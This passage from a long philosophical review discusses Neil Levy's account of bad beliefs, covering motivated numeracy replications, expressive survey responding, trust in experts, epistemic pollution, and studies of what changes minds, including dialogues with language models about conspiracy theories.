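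They also found, without having predicted it, that a participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the figures showed that gun bans increased crime. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the bans to fail. If so, people's expectations can affect how they read a table even when their politics give them no stake in the answer.

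### Attempts to repeat the result

Levy accepted the numeracy effect in *Bad Beliefs* and cited further studies in its support, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication in 2017, though a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project disputed it that year. Persson, Andersson and colleagues ran a larger test in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) counts that test among the studies that did not find the effect, while others class its results as mixed. Kahan and Peters responded to early failures by arguing that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans.

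*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) met that condition. The study recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Participants saw the original numbers attached to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control the pattern leaned the other way, with a political gap of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half.

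Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin cream and gun problems to 1,000 Americans recruited online. They found a numeracy effect when they classified people by their prior views on gun control, but not when they classified them by politics. Showing the figures as shaded lines of equal length instead of in a table raised accuracy by 75 percent on both topics. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, likewise found that political bias fell significantly when they simplified the problem. The effect of a motive to defend one's side should not depend on how researchers present the data, unless people can act on that motive only when the evidence is hard to read.

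On other topics the results are mixed. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read them equally well. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reports that people favoured data that fitted their attitudes to climate change. More numerate people judged the two sides' data more evenly, but the study could not determine whether numeracy affected how strongly people favoured their own side.

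Politics seems to affect how people read data on some topics, usually by a modest amount. The evidence no longer supports the claim that clever people are the most biased. That removes one reason to blame bad beliefs on motives, but it does not clearly favour Levy. If better reasoners are more accurate even about unwelcome facts, some bad beliefs may come from poor reasoning, though he denies that this is the main cause.

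### Wishes and prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the design of experiments on politically motivated reasoning. When a researcher switches a study's conclusion from "gun bans reduce crime" to "gun bans increase crime", she changes whether participants welcome it and also whether they find it believable, because people who want gun bans to work mostly think that they do. Either change could explain a difference in their answers. The same problem affects experiments on party endorsements, since a party's name changes both what people want to believe and whether they trust the endorser.

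Prior beliefs alone can lead people to disagree about the quality of a study, even if their wishes don't affect their judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all studies of gun bans are sound and reach the right conclusion 90 percent of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A new study finds that bans reduce crime. Someone who was already 90 percent confident of this should think it 62 percent likely that the study is sound, while someone who was 10 percent confident should think it 26 percent likely.

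Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, applies the objection to another of Kahan's experiments. Participants watched a film of a demonstration. Some heard that the protesters opposed abortion, and others that they opposed the American military's policy on gay recruits. Participants saw more obstruction and threatening behaviour when they did not share the protesters' cause. Williams believes in motivated reasoning, but he points out that participants may simply have already believed that people on their own side behave better. Someone with that belief will reasonably interpret an ambiguous shove in light of it.

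The participants' answers about the table of results are harder to explain in this way, because they had to say what the figures showed, not whether gun bans reduce crime. A person may reasonably distrust a study that contradicts everything she has heard, but her opinion of gun control is no evidence about whether 223 out of 298 is a larger share than 107 out of 128.

Williams mentions one explanation that requires no motive. People tend to judge an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion, even when the conclusion is as neutral as "Mice are insects". They are confusing whether the argument is valid with whether its conclusion is true. This explanation would not help Levy, because he needs people to respond well to their evidence, not merely to lack ulterior motives.

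Levy could argue instead that expectations help people decide when to check their work. Someone who adds up the bill for two coffees and gets $90 does the sum again, but someone who gets $9 does not. Similarly, a liberal who glances at the table and concludes that gun bans increase crime is surprised and looks again, while a conservative who reaches the same conclusion is not surprised and moves on. This would produce Kahan's original pattern, and it is a sensible way to use limited time, although some people will stop at a wrong answer.

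Stagnaro and his co-authors tested whether prior beliefs could explain their result. When they controlled for what participants already believed about the policy, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. The measure of belief was probably imperfect, so expectations may still explain some of the remaining effect, and Yu and Opfer's results suggest that expectations matter more than identity. But Stagnaro's team had a much better sample, and they concluded that some form of motivated thinking was involved.

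### Levy's arguments against Kahan

Levy thinks Kahan's account does not cover enough cases. In work that Levy cites, Kahan found that doubts about vaccines did not follow group identity, and other researchers found the same for opposition to genetically modified food. If people reason badly only when their identity is at stake, those who know more science should have more accurate beliefs on these topics, but Levy says this was not true of vaccines.

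The argument has weakened for vaccines since the pandemic. Levy acknowledges in a footnote that doubt about vaccines was becoming associated with the political right, perhaps because Trump's opposition to lockdowns had linked public health advice with Democrats. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, found that opinion about the disease was more polarised in the United States than in the other two countries. Levy replies that Kahan still has to explain why people doubted vaccines before the topic became political. That is a fair demand if identity is supposed to explain bad beliefs in general, but it doesn't rule out identity playing a part in vaccine doubt now.

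The change doesn't favour Kahan over Levy either. When a topic becomes a sign of group membership, people have a new motive to agree with their side, but they also begin to hear about it from politicians they trust, so both accounts predict the shift. Maguire's finding that Democrats and Republicans read vaccine data equally well fits Levy's account slightly better, since it suggests that they differed over which claims to trust.

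McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found little disagreement between partisans on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, which supports Levy's view that identity explains only some bad beliefs. But they also found that people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs, whereas Levy thinks that people who reject the science mostly reason just as well as those who accept it.

Levy also doubts that ideologies conflict with scientific findings as directly as many people assume. Evolution does contradict the belief that God made the world in seven days less than 10,000 years ago. But climate scepticism is usually explained as resistance to interference with free markets, and the people who object on these grounds often accept interference. The American right supports at least $20 billion a year in subsidies for fossil fuels, and Australia's conservative government considered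 subsidising coal-fired power stations. Fiscal conservatives want about as much government spending as other people do. Until fairly recently, Republicans and Democrats did not differ much on the environment, and in 1988 George H. W. Bush campaigned on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Levy concludes that climate scepticism became associated with the right for historical rather than ideological reasons.

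This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that conservatives reject climate science because it contradicts their principles, but Kahan does not need to think so. He and his co-authors say that claims can become badges of identity by strategy or by accident, and that people then have a motive to defend them even if their principles have no bearing on them. Levy anticipates this reply and answers that people are not passionately committed to defending much of anything, because the right cues can lead them to defend the opposite view. But that shows only that people have little attachment to particular claims. They could still be strongly attached to their group and switch claims whenever it does, as many Republicans did over Trump.

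### Cheap mistakes and social rewards

In his symposium paper, Dan Williams explains bad beliefs by incentives. He argues that people form biased beliefs when mistakes do them little harm and bias brings them large rewards. Someone who ignores bad reviews of a used car has to pay for the repairs. But a voter who ignores bad news about her party gains her friends' approval and loses nothing, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the election.

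In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams agrees that existing experiments cannot prove that motives are at work, since an inventive enough critic can always attribute the results to prior beliefs. He thinks researchers should compare how much each theory explains. His own theory is that party supporters become unconscious press secretaries. A press secretary looks for the best available case that the government is doing well, without asking whether it is. Similarly, people who have tied their interests to a party's success look for whatever makes the party look good, and come to believe it.

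Williams thinks this explains several facts better than its rivals:

- People are hard to fool in everyday life, so it is puzzling that they seem so easy to fool in politics. Incentives explain the difference, because everyday mistakes are expensive.
- Partisans often believe things that distress them. A wish to feel good about one's group cannot explain this, but a wish to argue for it can. Supporters of a party out of power, for instance, have a use for the belief that the economy is collapsing.
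- People cannot convince themselves of just anything. An advocate needs claims that others will find plausible, so evidence limits what she can believe.

The first of these is the most direct challenge to Levy, who thinks that people reason in much the same way about every subject. In an interview with Nautilus, Williams says that people mostly already have a preferred view of the world and look for arguments to support it. He does not think that propaganda usually dupes people who are seeking the truth, which is roughly what Levy thinks happens.

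Levy denies that politics is special. He says that the same deference and superficial thinking occur everywhere, and that people notice conflict with the evidence more in politics because they pay more attention there. He adds that his theory also predicts bad beliefs where mistakes have minor consequences. A mistake with serious consequences gives people evidence that they were wrong, and those who learn from their mistakes will correct it.

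Both theories therefore predict that bad beliefs will be rarer where mistakes are quickly punished, but they differ over rewards. If Levy is right, social approval should matter only as a sign of what is true, so a person who learned that her friends had no idea whether a claim was true should stop following them, whereas Williams's theory predicts that their approval would still attract her. The experiments on party cues offer some support for both theories. Many partisans followed their party less once they learned of its financial motives, but their view of the policy's merits did not change.

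Vaccine refusal is a difficult case for Williams, since parents who refuse vaccines seem to risk a great deal for social approval. He could answer that the risk to any one child is small as long as most other children are vaccinated. The expected harm from being wrong would then be low enough to fit his theory, but also to fit Levy's.

The two also disagree about people who avoid unwelcome information. Gadsby says that Presidents Bush and Johnson arranged to hear less from people who disagreed with them, and he considers this irrational. Levy replies that each president needed only to believe, correctly, that listening to opponents would reduce his confidence. Levy himself refuses to listen to climate sceptics because he sees no reason to put a well-justified belief at risk. But a president planning a war has access to experts on both sides and much more reason than a layperson to hear them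 out.

### Answers that people do not believe

Some apparent bias may be what Levy calls expressive responding, in which people support their side by giving survey answers they don't believe. His main example is the Trump voters who said that the photograph of the smaller inauguration crowd showed more people. Better educated Trump voters were much more likely to say this, which seems to fit Kahan's claim that knowledge makes partisans more biased. But when Schaffner and Luks told participants where the photographs came from, the effect of education disappeared. Education had probably just helped people recognise the photographs and see a chance to show support.

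Paying people for correct answers reduces expressive responding. Prior and colleagues (2015) found that small payments cut the partisan gap on factual questions from 12 percent to 6 percent. Bullock and colleagues (2015) got similar results, and larger payments reduced the gap further. Berinsky (2018), however, found little sign of expressive responding when he offered people a shorter survey instead of money.

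Levy thinks these experiments may understate the problem. Turning down money is an even stronger way to show loyalty, so payments may not move the most committed partisans. Some people may also have had no opinion until the researcher asked, and then made one up by considering what their side would say. Bullock found that only 15 percent of people answered "don't know" without payment, and payment made this answer much more common.

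If a small payment closes half of a partisan gap in answers, there is less bad belief for any theory to explain. How much less depends on why payment works. People who knew the right answer all along had no false belief, but others may have thought harder because a mistake would now cost them money, as Williams would predict.

Expressive responding cannot explain every case, since some people act on what they say, such as parents who leave their children unvaccinated. Levy also cites evidence that Republicans were less likely both to say they trusted the health insurance offered under Obama's reforms and to enrol in it.

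### Polarisation without motives

A third group of theorists agrees with Levy that motives are unnecessary, but does not rely on his account of trust and misleading signals. In their models, people who care only about the truth still end up with sharply different beliefs. As Williams notes, Benoît and Dubra (2019) showed that two such people can become more confident in opposite views after seeing the same evidence.

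This can happen when people disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose that arrests for carrying guns rise after a city bans concealed weapons. Ana thinks arrests mostly reflect how hard the police are looking, so she takes the rise as a sign that the ban is working. Ben thinks arrests mostly reflect how many people carry guns, so he takes it as a sign that the ban isn't working. Suppose also that on Ana's interpretation the rise is twice as likely if the ban works as if it doesn't, that on Ben's it is half as likely, and that each is 90 percent sure of their own interpretation. If Ana began 60 percent confident that the ban works and Ben began 40 percent confident, she should now be 72 percent confident and he should be 28 percent confident. The gap between them has widened from 20 points to 44.

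The philosopher Kevin Dorst's argument relies on the idea that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a rational person may be unsure what it supports. Someone who looks for a flaw in a study and finds one knows what to think of the study. If she finds none, she cannot tell whether the study is sound or she missed the flaw. So it makes sense to look hardest at studies that seem likely to be flawed, which will usually be the ones that contradict her beliefs. Over time she will find more flaws in the other side's evidence than in her own side's, and someone on the other side will do the opposite. Dorst thinks that each may be rational at every step, even if both could have predicted that their views would diverge.

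These theorists explain how people might polarise while examining the evidence for themselves. Levy's typical believer accepts the word of people she trusts instead of examining climate data. Levy also differs from these theorists in blaming a polluted environment, so on his account removing false signals should bring people closer together. But Ana and Ben would move apart even if every report they read were accurate.

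The models also treat both sides alike, so they can show how the two move apart but not why one ends up against the scientific consensus. Ana and Ben began with no expert to consult, whereas climate sceptics have thousands. Dorst and others who hold such views would have to explain why sceptics give the scientists' testimony so little weight, which is the question Levy's account of trust is meant to answer.

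## Deciding whom to trust when the signals are misleading

A layperson who hears scientists and sceptics disagree about the climate cannot check the evidence herself, so she has to judge the people instead. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem. Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson, among others, think ordinary people can often solve it by looking for marks of expertise. Levy thinks the signals around them are too misleading for that, which helps him explain why sceptics give climate scientists' testimony so little weight.

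### Marks of expertise

The table lists the criteria that philosophers recommend for deciding whom to trust and what can go wrong with each. The goodwill criterion comes from Dutilh Novaes, who argues in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust* that an informant deserves trust only if she is both competent and well disposed towards her listener. The other criteria are on Levy's list.

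| Mark | What it should show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The person has training and standing in the field | Some dissenters have them too, and universities gain from overstating the expertise of their staff |
| Track record | The person's predictions came true | Outsiders can check few predictions in specialised science |
| Skill in argument | The person can answer a rival's objections | A practised debater seems to have an answer to everything |
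| Honesty | The person shares data, admits mistakes and declares conflicts of interest | Each side accuses the other of dishonesty |
| Agreement with other experts | Many specialists reached the same answer | A field that shut out dissenters would also agree |
| Goodwill | The person will not exploit the listener | People on one's own side can be exploitative |

Credentials can mislead. The American scientist Rex Fleming has a doctorate in atmospheric science and has published in reputable journals, yet he argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming.

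Track records are a good guide to whom to trust when a prediction is public and has a deadline. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had argued for invading Iraq, said his side would have a credibility problem if American forces found no weapons of mass destruction within five months. They found none, and anyone could see he had been wrong. Predictions about the climate are harder for outsiders to judge. Sceptics seem committed to predicting that temperatures will not rise with carbon dioxide. Temperatures have risen, but sceptics answer that scientists tampered with the records.

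Disputes about honesty can be circular in the same way. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. In one email, a leading scientist, Phil Jones, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Three inquiries found no scientific misconduct, but sceptics replied that the inquiries were fraudulent too.

A suspicious observer may learn little from even a clear consensus. The biochemist Michael Behe defends intelligent design, which most scientists regard as creationism presented as science, and his own university department posted a notice disowning it. We would expect his colleagues to do this if his claims were badly supported, but also if scientists united against dissenters. Someone who finds both explanations equally likely learns nothing from the notice about whether Behe is right.

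### Epistemic pollution

Levy calls such misleading signals epistemic pollution. Some of it deliberately imitates the marks of expertise. Climate sceptics set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports copied the format and section headings of those by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. A small group of right-wing doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians, and many people mistook its condemnation of gender reassignment surgery for the profession's view. The much larger American Academy of Pediatrics took a more positive view.

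Epistemic polluters can mislead people without making false claims. Levy notes that much of the research tobacco companies funded was sound, but it drew attention away from smoking by focusing on other causes of cancer, such as genes and indoor pollution. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall (2019) model how companies can mislead policymakers by publicising only some genuine findings. Suppose a chemical is harmful, but twenty out of a hundred small, honest studies miss the harm by chance. A company could publicise only those twenty without telling a lie. In their models, policymakers who hear from such a company can become steadily more confident of something false while scientists converge on the truth, even if the policymakers also hear from the scientists.

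Respectable institutions also pollute the epistemic environment. Universities push for citations, journals prefer positive results, and researchers exaggerate their findings to get into the news, which leaves the public with the impression that each discovery overturns the last.

Pollution leads people to trust impostors, but it also gives them reason to trust real experts less. Suppose that 90 percent of real experts have a certain qualification and only 10 percent of impostors do. If a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be an expert or an impostor, learning that he has the qualification should make her 90 percent confident that he is an expert. If the share of impostors with the qualification rises to 60 percent, learning that he has it should make her only 60 percent confident, even if he is a real expert who has done nothing wrong.

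Misleading signals can fool knowledgeable people too. In the 1980s the soil scientist Edward Krug argued that natural processes caused most of the acidity that others attributed to acid rain. Other scientists soon refuted him, but opponents of regulation went on promoting his work. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes once used Krug's arguments to teach her students both sides of the acid rain debate, as she admits in *Merchants of Doubt*, a well-known exposé of such campaigns that she later co-wrote.

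### A conservative who rejects climate science

Levy's central example, from his *Response to Commentators*, is a conservative whose friends, news programmes and politicians all dismiss climate change. Her friends also live as if it were no threat, which suggests they mean what they say. She has some reason to believe that her side hears from real experts, since a few qualified scientists reject the consensus. Judith Curry, a climate scientist with well-regarded publications, has expressed her doubts to committees of the US House of Representatives.

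The conservative usually also knows that most climate scientists disagree with her. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Levy describes two answers sceptics give. Some deny that there is a consensus, and cite a petition that thousands of scientists are said to have signed. Levy replies that few signatories have expertise in climate science, so the petition is compatible with 97 percent agreement among climate experts. Other sceptics accept that the scientists agree but say dissenters would lose their funding.

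To take some invented numbers, suppose she starts out undecided and treats the agreement on her own side as a single witness who is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that climate scientists would report warming 95 percent of the time if it were happening. Her conclusion then depends on how often she thinks they would report warming if it were not happening.

| Chance that scientists would report warming if it were not happening | Her confidence that it is happening |
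|---|---|
| 5 percent | 83 percent |
| 24 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 32 percent |
| 80 percent | 23 percent |

She can disagree with the scientists without ignoring them, but she has to think there is at least a one-in-four chance that they would report warming whether or not it was real. Stories about stolen emails and grant money might lead her to think so, particularly if she hears them from people she trusts.

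But broadcasters and politicians also have sponsors. If she suspects that her own side would deny warming 70 percent of the time even if it were real, and that scientists would report it 80 percent of the time even if it were not, the two sources nearly cancel out, leaving her about 51 percent confident that it is happening. Her denial is therefore reasonable only if she has grounds to suspect the scientists more than her own side.

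### Why trust one's own side?

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Alex Worsnip asks what those grounds could be. He finds two possible answers in the book and rejects both.

One answer is that trust is a social fact. Liberals trust Anthony Fauci, conservatives trust Donald Trump, and it is rational for each group to form its beliefs accordingly. Worsnip replies that this would put trust beyond criticism, so that people could believe or dismiss whomever they liked. The other answer is that people have good reason to trust those like themselves, who share their values and are less likely to exploit them. Worsnip objects that politicians exploit their own supporters too, and that an honest person can still be badly wrong.

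He adds that who counts as "people like me" depends on accidents of birth. If the conservative had grown up in another family or gone to another school, she would have trusted different people, but her upbringing has no effect on which people are reliable. Epistemologists call such causes irrelevant influences on belief, and many think discovering them should make a person less confident.

Worsnip agrees with Levy that laypeople have great difficulty telling good sources from bad ones, but he concludes that someone who cannot decide between conflicting witnesses should suspend judgment. That might excuse a conservative for not accepting climate science, but not for believing that it is false.

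The conservative has reason to take her network's opinion seriously because she believes it is in touch with experts, but the scientists she rejects are experts themselves. In a later paper, *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) says that people like her handle testimony correctly but have false background beliefs about who is reliable, and that they are not to blame for holding those beliefs.

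That is the answer Levy needs, and it is plausible if she took those beliefs from parents and friends whom she had every reason to trust. But Worsnip's point about upbringing also applies to them. Levy accepts that having reliable sources is a matter of luck, and that someone with bad sources would have an equally convincing story about why they were good. He does not explain why learning this should leave her confidence unchanged. If it should not, she ought to become more doubtful, and so perhaps should many people who accept climate science only because their friends do.

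### Authorities who disagree

Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield share Levy's hope of improving people's epistemic environment, but think that his defence of deference discredits it. In the journal *Episteme*, Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, argue as follows:

1. Levy holds that deference is rational because people who defer to others acquire knowledge that nobody could acquire alone.
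2. Some deference has the opposite effect. Burke and his companions relied on other people's knowledge of navigation, but rejected what the Yandruwandha could have taught them about food. They did defer to others, but only to their own kind.
3. Levy therefore needs a way to distinguish good deference from the narrow kind.
4. He says that people should stay within their abilities. It is easy to see who has the marks of an expert, but a layperson who tries to judge who really understands the subject is guessing.
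5. When two people with the same marks disagree, the marks cannot settle which of them to believe. Simpson and Handfield imagine a student whose biology professor says that evidence established evolutionary theory, while her philosophy professor says that biologists accept it through something like indoctrination.
6. Choosing whichever authority one happens to prefer is then as reckless as trying to work everything out alone. The missing criterion must come from the critical thinking that Levy wanted to do without.

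Simpson and Handfield give the example of a member of a doomsday cult whose clever and charismatic leader has named the day on which the world will end. When the day passes, the leader explains why the world did not end and names a date twelve months later. An apparently credible outsider tells the follower that she has joined a cult. She may not understand the leader's calculations, and he still has all the marks of authority. But she can see that his story does not add up, and they think she should stop believing him. If Levy tells her to defer to the leader because he is an authority, he gives bad advice.

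Levy replies that they have misread him, partly because of how he presented his argument. He says he calls deference rational because testimony is evidence and people respond to it much as a Bayesian would, not because deference succeeds. He now describes the long discussion of cultural evolution in his book as inessential to the argument. He also denies recommending uncritical deference, since he thinks people are already vigilant about what others tell them.

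This is a fair correction, though the book makes the misreading easy. In it, Levy recommends "relatively unquestioning deference to authoritative sources" and says that people should not assess the sources' expertise for themselves. This advice is compatible with the correction if he means that people should rely on their ordinary sense of whom to trust rather than investigate.

On the cult, Levy rejects the rule that people should heavily discount a source whenever they think they have caught it making excuses. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of this, saying they switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. When a layperson thinks she has found a flaw in what experts say, she has usually made a mistake, and Levy thinks she should never conclude otherwise without help from someone with expertise. That does not tell the follower which experts to ask. Levy's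 discussion of track records provides a better answer than the one he gives. The leader, like Krauthammer, made a public prediction with a deadline, and it failed, whereas the switch to "climate change" is not a failed prediction. The follower needs no expertise to see that the leader's prediction failed, and the leader should lose nearly all his credibility.

Levy also suspects that far fewer people believe strange conspiracy theories than polls suggest. *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (2026) describes a survey in which he and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six familiar conspiracy theories and an invented one, that the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Those who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the others, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. More than half of those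 who endorsed it also agreed both that the coronavirus was a myth and that 5G phone networks were spreading it. Levy concludes that many of these answers were jokes or provocations. This helps explain reports of the most bizarre beliefs, but not climate scepticism, which he thinks is mostly sincere.

### Doing one's own research

If laypeople cannot easily tell whom to trust, they might try to examine the arguments for themselves, as Cassam recommends. Levy sides with Kripke, who would dismiss dubious arguments without examining them. Levy's main reason is that such research is hard to do well.

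Levy considers what it would take to refute Fleming, whose argument concerns the passage of radiation through the atmosphere. He found even the Wikipedia article on the relevant equation very difficult, and he estimates that he would need hundreds of hours of study, beginning with school mathematics. Many climate scientists would need days or weeks because they specialise in something else, so they leave the job to colleagues.

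Amateurs also go wrong in history, which looks easier because historians write in ordinary language. In a 2019 book, the writer Naomi Wolf argued that British courts had become harsher towards gay men in the later nineteenth century. She took the words "death recorded" in trial records to mean that a man had been executed. During a live radio interview, the historian Matthew Sweet told her that courts used the phrase when they did not intend to carry out the sentence. Wolf had not been careless, since the book grew out of an Oxford doctoral thesis that experts had supervised and examined, and a prominent human rights lawyer had read the phrase as she did. None of them knew enough about that legal practice.

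Cassam accepts that ordinary people cannot master the physics behind theories about the 9/11 attacks, but he thinks they can still use intellectual virtues, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, to choose between experts. His example is the Holocaust denier David Irving, whom the historian Richard Evans exposed in *Telling Lies about Hitler*. Levy answers that a layperson cannot check Evans's claims about the archives either. He suspects that most readers, himself and Cassam included, find Evans convincing partly because they already know that historians agree with him.

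Scientists also ignore evidence against their views. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth and the Sun were far too young for evolution to have taken place. Darwin and his supporters could not refute him, so they set the problem aside, and later physics proved them right. The same habit can prolong a mistake. Doctors long believed that acid, often brought on by stress, caused stomach ulcers. The main cause was bacteria, but some doctors wanted to fine colleagues who said so. Levy defends the habit by arguing that puzzling results are so common that a scientist who stopped to resolve each one would never finish anything.

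Levy sets a condition on deference to experts, because he thinks a consensus is reliable only after experts from every relevant field have tested it over a long period. Climate science met that condition long ago, but the response to Covid had not when he was writing. He therefore thought it reasonable to question lockdowns, which depended on economics and social policy as well as epidemiology. Even then, he thought nearly everyone would form more accurate beliefs by deferring.

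The philosopher Eric Winsberg suggests that laypeople can apply a test like this to climate science. They can see that it draws on many disciplines that would notice one another's errors, that the IPCC reviews it, and that well-funded opponents have searched it for faults. This looks like the best way for the conservative to break the tie between her side and the scientists. Levy objects that sceptics also have several disciplines, their own panel and hostile critics. He concedes that they have far less depth of support, but says he knows this only through testimony, which someone who distrusts the witnesses will not accept.

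Dogmatism protects only people who are already right. A climate sceptic who correctly followed Levy's advice would ignore climate scientists, just as Levy ignores sceptics.

### Intellectual virtues

Cassam attributes many bad beliefs to a lack of intellectual virtue. The Blog of the APA's *Science Denial* (2026) describes the harsher view of the philosophers Nadler and Shapiro that people with such beliefs "think badly" and should know it.

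Williams argues that virtues such as humility, curiosity and a willingness to treat beliefs as hypotheses do lead to accurate beliefs, citing Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Tetlock ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. The best of them, whom he called superforecasters, consistently outperformed the others. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster was a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself, which was about three times as strong a predictor as intelligence.

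Levy gives two reasons to doubt that superforecasters' success shows the general value of revising one's beliefs often. Feedback in political forecasting is slow and nobody does very well, so we may learn little from success there about subjects with real experts, to whom laypeople can defer. He also attributes much of the superforecasters' success to techniques that anyone can learn, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Tetlock's results partly support him, since a tutorial of about an hour improved forecasters' accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year. But a person who keeps revising her beliefs also seems more likely to notice that she trusts the wrong people, and Levy does not explain why that habit would be useless outside forecasting.

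Marco Meyer, Mark Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin tested the connection more directly. They developed a questionnaire that measures epistemic vice and found that people with higher scores were more likely to accept misinformation about Covid. Levy suspects that respondents can tell what the questions are for. Those who want to provoke researchers or show which side they are on may claim both to be closed-minded and to believe the misinformation.

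In a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control, 4 percent of respondents said they had drunk or gargled with bleach or other cleaning products to protect themselves from Covid. Levy reports that Litman and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with added questions to catch insincere or inattentive people, such as whether the respondent had ever died of a heart attack. The result almost vanished once they excluded those who failed these checks. Levy's suspicion about Meyer's result would need to be tested in the same way.

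Levy doubts that teaching the virtues would help much, even if they matter. He thinks people develop a sense of whom to trust as they grow up, and that most adults already use it well. He adds that people who devise conspiracy theories often display the virtues. They search tirelessly for evidence, notice anomalies and consider unpopular explanations, but have no colleagues to correct them.

### What changes minds

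Sceptics tend to underestimate how far scientists agree, so researchers have tried telling them. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested such a message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. This raised their estimate of the consensus by almost half a standard deviation, but it strengthened their belief in climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase their support for public action. A message that also said scientists regard climate change as a crisis was no more effective.

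Levy would expect information about the consensus to have little effect on people who distrust the scientists. However, the consensus messages had more effect on people with lower trust in climate scientists and on people on the right, who were among those who had most underestimated the agreement. If these people had believed that scientists would report warming whatever the facts were, the messages should not have influenced them.

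Detailed argument seems to have a larger effect, at least on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then discussed it for three rounds with a language model instructed to change their minds by answering that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that low two months later. A control group that discussed an unrelated topic changed much less.

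In follow-up work, the same researchers varied the model's instructions. Most variations made no difference, but the dialogues stopped working when the model could not present facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and the effect was about the same.

These results are awkward for Levy, who thinks that laypeople rely mainly on judgments about sources and cannot evaluate the arguments themselves. He could reply that participants took the facts on trust, since few could have checked a claim about the temperature at which steel weakens. Both descriptions of the source also suggested competence, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a source they distrusted. Levy gets more support from a later study by Costello and colleagues (2026), which found that a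 model instructed to argue *for* a conspiracy theory persuaded undecided people about as well as one that argued against it. Most people seem to respond to what looks like good evidence without being able to tell reliably whether it is, which is why Levy thinks that what they are exposed to matters so much.

### Cleaning up the environment

Levy compares epistemic pollution to ordinary pollution. Most people would be better off without it, but nobody can do much about it alone, and some polluters profit from it. He therefore expects reducing it to require some coercion by governments or other powerful institutions.

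Most of Levy's proposals in *Bad Beliefs* concern science itself. Universities should stop paying fees to fake journals and give no credit for articles in them. The librarian Jeffrey Beall kept a well-known but controversial list of such journals until 2016, and Levy thinks a committee of scientists could do the job better and more safely. Journals should publish failed replications, and researchers should register their hypotheses in advance. Funding bodies could discourage scientists from exaggerating their results to the press. Levy admits none of this would restore trust quickly, because people who distrust an institution will also distrust its reforms.

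By 2026 Levy had turned to more political remedies. He wants to separate scientific findings from the policies people associate with them, so that accepting climate change does not commit anyone to a particular view of regulation. He also wants people to hear the findings from others who share their values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution or chief executives who urge action on the climate. Republicans who accept climate science can be especially persuasive to other Republicans, but he says they are becoming hard to find and may lose their credibility by accepting it. He suggests that teachers should have students argue in groups, and should show them how messy science is so that they don't lose faith in it at the first scandal.

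Simpson and Handfield think that Levy's account of deference undermines these plans. Somebody has to decide which journals are fake and which experts have been bought. Those who decide must examine methods, motives and track records, often outside their own fields, and cannot simply defer. If it is rational to defer to people just because they are authorities, Levy cannot explain why those who decide should behave differently. Simpson and Handfield add that a community learns best when some members explore while others rely on what it already knows.

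Levy agrees that communities need this mixture, and answers that experts should dissent within their own narrow fields and defer elsewhere. Toxicologists can then identify the fake toxicology journals. But a government that wants to act on their list still has to choose which toxicologists to consult, so it faces the same problem as the layperson.

Dutilh Novaes doubts that such measures can work while powerful people benefit from pollution. Polluters spread false signals about who is competent and well-meaning, and they will fight any attempt to stop them. Before Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, for example, the country's Supreme Court tried to counter a disinformation campaign by President Jair Bolsonaro and his supporters against the electronic voting system. The court prevailed after a bitter political struggle, partly because Brazil's institutions still checked one another's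 power. Levy agrees, and says he is deeply pessimistic that any strategy will do much to reduce the problem.

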